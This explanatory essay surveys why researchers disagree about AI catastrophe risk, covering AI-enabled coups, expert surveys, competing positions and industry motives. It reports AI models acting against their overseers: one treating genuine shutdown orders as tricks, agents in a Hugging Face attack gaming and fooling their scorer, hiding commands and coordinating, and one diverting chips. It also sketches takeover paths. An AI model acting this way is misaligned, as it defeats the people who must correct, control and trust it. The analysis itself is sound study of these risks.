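Making AI that always obeyed its operators would be a strong defence against an AI that hired people to help it rebel, but it would do little to stop a coup, because the AI would obey the plotters too. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* remarks that if AIs took over a country on someone's orders and handed that person the power, it would seem that "alignment is working". An off switch wouldn't help the public either if the plotters controlled it.

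It therefore matters whom the AI obeys, but an AI that obeys the government may still not serve the public. Kulveit points out that if a government's AI served the president personally, a republic could become a dictatorship. If it served the state as an institution, officials might eventually just approve whatever it proposed.

One possible defence is to train AI to refuse illegal orders, as a soldier should. But a model can misjudge its orders, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in *SysAdmin* when it mistook genuine orders to stop for attempts to trick it. Developers could reduce this risk by training models to refuse to help with a coup but never to resist being shut down. Plotters could still retrain or replace such a model, so other people would need to check it for secret loyalties and control who could change it. Sharing access to the most capable systems would also make it harder for one group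 to overpower everyone else.

Preventing rebellion would still matter during a coup. The same commenter argues that plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power and couldn't easily use people to monitor it. If the AI was secretly misaligned, they might remove everyone who could have stopped it and then lose power to it.

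## Why do researchers disagree about how serious the danger is?

People who have studied AI for years give wildly different odds of disaster. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's models, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe below 0.01%. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of AI 2027, puts it at 70%. *The Economics of p(doom)* comes close to both figures by changing the inputs to its branching tree, which starts from the arrival of transformative AI (AI that changes the economy as deeply as the Industrial Revolution did):

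| Input | Scenario close to Kokotajlo's figure | Scenario close to LeCun's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI arrives | 95% | 50% |
| AI then takes over | 80% | 1% |
| Its objectives do not match human ones | 80% | 1% |
| If they do match, nobody can correct it | 80% | 1% |
| Total risk | 73% | 0.01% |

The inputs are illustrations that neither LeCun nor Kokotajlo supplied, but they show where such a gap can come from. The totals differ by a factor of about 7,300, almost all of it due to different assumptions about what happens after transformative AI arrives. The chance that it arrives at all accounts for less than a factor of two.

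### What researchers answer depends on the question

According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines in January 2024 reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The figure comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, for which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people in October 2023. The respondents had all recently published in leading AI journals or conferences, and were 15% of those invited.

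The team asked random groups different questions. One group of 1,321 people estimated the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and their median answer was 5%. Another group of 661 estimated the chance that this would happen because humans could not control advanced AI, and their median answer was 10%.

The second event is one way the first could happen, so it can't be more likely. The two groups' answers were closer than their medians of 5% and 10%, since 47% of the first group and 51% of the second gave at least a 10% chance. Many people answer in round numbers, so a small difference in opinion was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

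Answers also varied widely around the median. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, calculated that the middle 90% of answers to the first question ran from 0% to 70%. On a question that everyone received, 68% thought good long-run outcomes more likely than bad ones, but even among these optimists, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

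*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that asked researchers for their worries instead of probabilities. In mid-2024, the team at University College London invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers to take part, and analysed 4,260 responses. The stated response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, but only 5.3% finished it. When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", about 3% named existential risk, fewer than named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) or jobs (7%).

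This is consistent with the earlier survey, because a researcher can see a 5% chance of extinction and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as forecasters and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. That is fair, but asking only for a top worry leaves out everyone's second and third. Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, also warns in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% leaves out related answers. Another 4% named alignment and control, and 1% named human disempowerment.

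*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent large survey of experts. In late 2025, it asked 272 experts about 24 risks over three rounds, in which they could see one another's reasoning and revise their answers. On average, the experts who rated misalignment gave it about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody took extra precautions, and 9% if companies and governments made pragmatic efforts.

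Those figures look far more alarming than 5% with no deadline, but the threshold for catastrophe is much lower. A catastrophe in this study could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so a bad enough software failure would count. The experts also gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with precautions. At least one of them probably deserved a lower figure, and people asked to divide probabilities among five levels of harm may be reluctant to assign almost none to the highest level.

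No newer results are available to compare with the 2023 survey. Its team ran another in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* still described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. Kauk still used the 2023 answers as the human benchmark in November 2026.

### Why the percentages are weak evidence

Knowing how AI works doesn't make researchers good at predicting what it will do to the world. Grace and colleagues say this too, and their survey supports it. When they asked researchers when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, the combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047, but asking the same thing about every occupation moved the date to 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the wording probably explains most of the 69-year gap.

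The respondents also expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, which would put the mathematics in the 2040s at the earliest. But Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and the community behind Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, certified the proof. One early success doesn't refute a forecast made in probabilities, but it's a large error on a subject that AI researchers should understand better than the fate of humanity.

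Researchers can at least check forecasts about the near future quickly. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared predictions with results and found the median forecast mostly accurate on tests related to AI research. Three-quarters of those forecasters also gave more than a 10% chance that AI better than humans at everything would lead to something as bad as extinction. Their accuracy is a reason to take their forecasts of test scores a year ahead seriously, but it is very little evidence that they are right about extinction, because nobody has a track record of predicting that.

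Small probabilities are especially hard to estimate. In a study that Grace and colleagues cite, the public's estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. People gave much lower estimates when they were shown the odds of other rare events as examples. AI researchers may be less easily swayed because they are used to numbers, but nobody has shown that they are unaffected. In the same forecasting project, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among people with excellent forecasting records and 3% among AI experts.

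Survey results also depend on who responds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard University, answering nearly the same question as Grace's first group, had a median of around 50% before the event. People who choose to attend an event about AI and extinction are not a random sample. A milder version of this problem could affect any survey that most recipients don't answer. Grace and colleagues checked for this bias and found no large effect, and only about 10% of their respondents had thought extensively about the social impact of smarter-than-human AI. But Margaret Mitchell, a researcher in AI ethics, questioned in Scientific American who answers such surveys and which conferences the surveys leave out.

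Agreement would not necessarily mean the estimates were right, either. Kauk put the first group's question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models' answers varied much less than people's, but Kauk thinks the models are probably echoing published polls and other human writing, in which case their answers are not independent evidence.

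The surveys are still good evidence that concern about extreme outcomes and confidence that things will go well are both common among AI researchers. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) recorded no expert agreement on how likely loss of control is, and later surveys haven't found any.

### A tool or an agent?

Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with a background in machine learning for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, and 111 of them (about 10%) took part. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

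The answers tended to come in two bundles. Some people saw AI as a controllable tool: they thought future AIs would have no goals of their own, that warnings of catastrophe were overstated and that people could always switch a misbehaving system off. Others saw it as an uncontrollable agent that would develop drives to preserve itself and gain control. The average ratings differed by profession:

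| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

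The professions hardly differ on whether AI will develop drives for self-preservation, but they differ far more on whether people could switch it off. A good part of the dispute therefore seems to be about human control rather than machine psychology. The figures for safety researchers are shaky because the sample included at most about ten of them, most from a single fellowship programme.

Many respondents to Field's survey didn't know the theory behind the fear. Only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, while 63% had at most heard of it. (The abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all.) People who knew the term were less likely to think that AIs would remain tools without goals (29% versus 41%).

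Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity rather than real disagreement, but the evidence is thin. The correlation between knowing the term and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was 0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. The cause could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. And when Field gave respondents short passages to read, including one by Stuart Russell on alignment, their opinions barely changed. The groups were too small to rule out a modest effect, but the passages ought to have had a larger one if respondents simply lacked information.

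### The case each side makes

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares state the bleakest position in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" is superintelligence, AI far better than people at every kind of thinking, not today's chatbots. They argue that developers grow an AI more than they design it. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the behaviour looks right, and nobody can tell from those numbers which goals the AI has. Many different goals would produce the same good behaviour in training but different behaviour later. In their view, if a superintelligence ended up with the wrong goal, people would lose a conflict with it and have no chance to try again.

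The strongest part of the case is the claim that there would be no second attempt. Engineers normally learn from failures, but the argument describes one that would kill everyone who could learn from it. Still, the conclusion can be nearly certain only if every step is. Thorstad and Gallow's objections to counting possible goals apply to the step from "we can't verify its goals" to "its goals will almost surely be deadly." Field notes that Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has written extensively on AI safety, nevertheless puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%.

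Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, consider the danger very serious but not certain. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and co-authors argue that an unlikely event can be as worrying as a likely one if it is severe enough. They believe there are "difficult-to-dismiss scenarios" in which all of humanity is in peril. They propose building AI that explains the world without pursuing goals in it. On this view, the risk comes from one kind of design, which people could choose not to build.

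Dario Amodei heads Anthropic, a company that builds the kind of system that worries him. In an older interview quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" at between 10% and 25%. That range covers people and governments misusing AI as well as AI going wrong by itself, so it is not an estimate of the chance of a takeover. In the November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei called for mandatory outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next, but he opposes a general pause. Saeri and colleagues' experts lend this middle position some support, since they thought pragmatic measures would roughly halve the risk from misalignment. Some critics will answer that halving the risk is not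 nearly enough, and others will object that nobody measured the risk to begin with.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI will be transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also from November 2026, they argue that its effects will arrive as fast as people and organisations change. They see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. They think AI research might be automated without leading to superintelligence. They want to reform institutions and make society more resilient, which they call the most neglected defence.

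The view that slow adoption will limit the danger fits much of the evidence. Models that choose experiments better than human experts still fail to invent a good training method, and a factory takes years to build however clever the planner. The view is weaker on harms that don't depend on slow institutions. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, did not need anyone to adopt them first. Companies racing each other may also hand over work to AI faster than is prudent.

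LeCun and many less famous researchers think the whole scenario is based on a misunderstanding of AI. They object that only evolved creatures have a wish to dominate, and that current models lack much of what real intelligence needs. One of Field's respondents wrote that language models "are non-agential and have no intrinsic motivations or objectives". One of O'Donovan's respondents complained that people can't see that current AI is "a fancy description of various statistical methods". Another worried about what people do with far stupider AI, not about anything like Skynet.

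This argument usefully corrects the films and explains why so many researchers name misuse first, but it describes an idle model. Once the same model has a task, tools and several hours, it has an objective, even if a person supplied it. ROME did not need an inner life to divert its chips. The sceptics' better argument is that people choose what to build. *The Economics of p(doom)* uses the label "We Just Won't Build Unfriendly AI" for the scenario closest to LeCun's figure. That scenario requires developers to recognise an unfriendly AI before they deploy it, and to resist deploying it even when a rival might.

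### One incident, two readings

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, was one of three outside investigators who spent six days at OpenAI studying the Hugging Face attack. The agents had already worked out how to get the answers, but they kept going in order to understand and fool the system that would score them. Cotra told Axios, in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, that this was like students stealing an answer key and then hunting for the surveillance footage. Cotra had expected to find that a few agents had got out separately and gone looking for answer keys.

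Some agents had also risked failing their own tasks to help the group, and some had disguised the commands they ran. Cotra was much more alarmed. The incident felt to Cotra more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full takeover that would begin inside an AI company. Cotra expected that within six months the best agents could probably keep a hidden operation running on a developer's computers. A takeover would need several further steps, with each generation of models helping to conceal and enlarge the operation.

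Some readers of Cotra's account were less alarmed. They thought the agents were trying very hard to complete a task, and had messaged one another, hidden information and influenced the scorer because doing so helped. In their view, calling the agents rogue added drama but explained nothing more. Others wondered why OpenAI had not simply run the test on machines disconnected from the outside world.

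The calmer reading is probably right about motive, but it is less reassuring than it seems, because the instrumental argument predicts that agents will work against the people in charge when that serves a task. The calmer reading also doesn't easily explain why an agent would sacrifice its own score for others. Cutting the connection would have stopped this attack, but Cotra calls relying on secure test environments alone a "losing battle", because more capable agents with the same motives will find more holes.

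"More than halfway" is a feeling, since there is no scale for measuring progress from cheating on a test to ruling the world. The remaining steps could be much harder than the first ones. The investigators also had to rely heavily on AI agents to read more than 70,000 messages and files, and one of those agents had taken part in the attack. They don't think it deceived them, but they can't confirm that. The prediction about hidden operations is more useful than the "more than halfway" claim because it can be checked around the end of February 2027.

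### Where they part ways

Much of the disagreement is about whether trained systems will have lasting goals. An agent whose goal disappears when its task ends can do damage, but it can't wait years until there are enough robots to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training on long, difficult tasks to produce systems that keep their goals. Those who see AI as a tool expect the goals to remain the user's. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked researchers how likely it was that some advanced AI systems would have each of 11 traits by 2043. Only "take actions to attain power" had a median answer below an even chance. The typical respondent thus doubted the trait on which the feared scenario most depends, though many disagreed.

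The speed of AI progress matters almost as much. If abilities grow gradually, each generation of AI is only a little harder to control than the last. In a survey by Grace and colleagues, the median respondent gave about an even chance that one argument for rapid change was broadly right. It held that AI doing nearly all research would speed up technological progress more than tenfold within five years. Yet the median respondent gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at every profession two years after machines could first outperform people at every task. Respondents seem to find rapid acceleration plausible in general but doubt that it will happen by a particular date.

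Researchers also disagree about whether small failures will give clear warning before large ones. Those who expect them to can see the Hugging Face attack as reassuring, since it was embarrassing, investigators studied it, and developers can fix what went wrong. Cotra fears it may be one of the last clear warnings, because the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer and made little effort to hide from people. A more careful group might leave investigators nothing to find.

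Researchers also disagree about how much the physical world would hold an AI back. Kapoor and his co-authors think factories, laws and habits slow everything down. AI 2027 treats them as obstacles that a superintelligence would find ways around. In January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* noted that researchers had described the paths from loss of control to catastrophe only in broad terms. It pointed out that computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. AI 2027 appeared three months later and filled in many of the steps, but its scenario is untested.

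The underlying disagreement is about who has the burden of proof. Sceptics want evidence that a takeover could happen before anyone takes precautions, while the other side wants developers to show that their systems are safe. A rough calculation shows why neither side gives way. Suppose a precaution would halve the risk of human extinction but delay medical advances, so that a million people die who would have been saved. With 8 billion people alive, halving a 1% risk would save 40 million lives on average, so the precaution would be worth it. Halving a 0.01% risk would save only 400,000, so it wouldn't be. Nobody can measure the actual risk, so both sides can calculate correctly and still reach opposite conclusions.

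Uuk and colleagues, who found the evidence for loss of control only "weakly plausible", argue that this calls for gathering better evidence rather than dismissing the danger. They add that a risk with a long, complicated chain of causes will always look less proven than a simple one, even if it is just as great. This is true, but a false alarm with a long chain of causes would look just as unproven. They sensibly advise regulators to keep investing in tests without taking resources away from dangers with stronger evidence.

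The answers to these questions are related. Someone who expects explosive growth will also expect less warning and see slow factories as less of an obstacle. This may be why opinions cluster at the extremes, since a few shared assumptions push every answer in the same direction.

### Is the fear good for business?

Many people suspect that AI companies spread the fear themselves. A product that could end the world sounds impressive to investors, and strict rules can keep out smaller rivals. When Amodei set out his plan in November 2026, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage.

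This argument has some merit. Testing and risk assessments take up a smaller share of a giant company's income than of a start-up's. The executives who backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, run companies that are already ahead. But a mandatory wait before using a strong model to build a stronger one would mostly hold back the leading companies, which suggests that staying ahead is not the only aim of those asking for it.

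The suspicion fits ordinary employees less well. In July 2026, more than 1,100 people working at AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Many of them presumably own shares that would lose value if progress slowed. The letter doesn't prove that they are right or that their colleagues agree, and signing it was a smaller sacrifice than resigning. But it does show that some people other than executives and their publicists share the concern.

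Karanam found that about the same share of researchers in industry and in universities named existential risk as their main worry. In Field's small survey, people in industry were the most likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. These results suggest that companies are not the source of the fear, since one would expect their own employees to be the most frightened if they were. Safety researchers were the least likely to call the risks overstated in Field's survey, but they have interests of their own, because their funding depends on the danger being real. The charity Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on AI risk, helped pay for the survey by Grace and colleagues.

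The European Union's code of practice lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks that developers must assess and mitigate. This work costs companies money, which is some reason to doubt that they invented the danger as advertising. But regulators can be wrong, and they can adopt an industry's language when they bring in its experts.

Motives don't show whether the danger is real. Companies can profit from alarm, and at least as easily from reassurance. Saeri and colleagues point out that a developer who slows down for safety bears the burden alone, while everyone shares the benefit. A company can therefore believe its own warnings and still recklessly keep building, because it thinks someone less careful would otherwise build powerful AI first.
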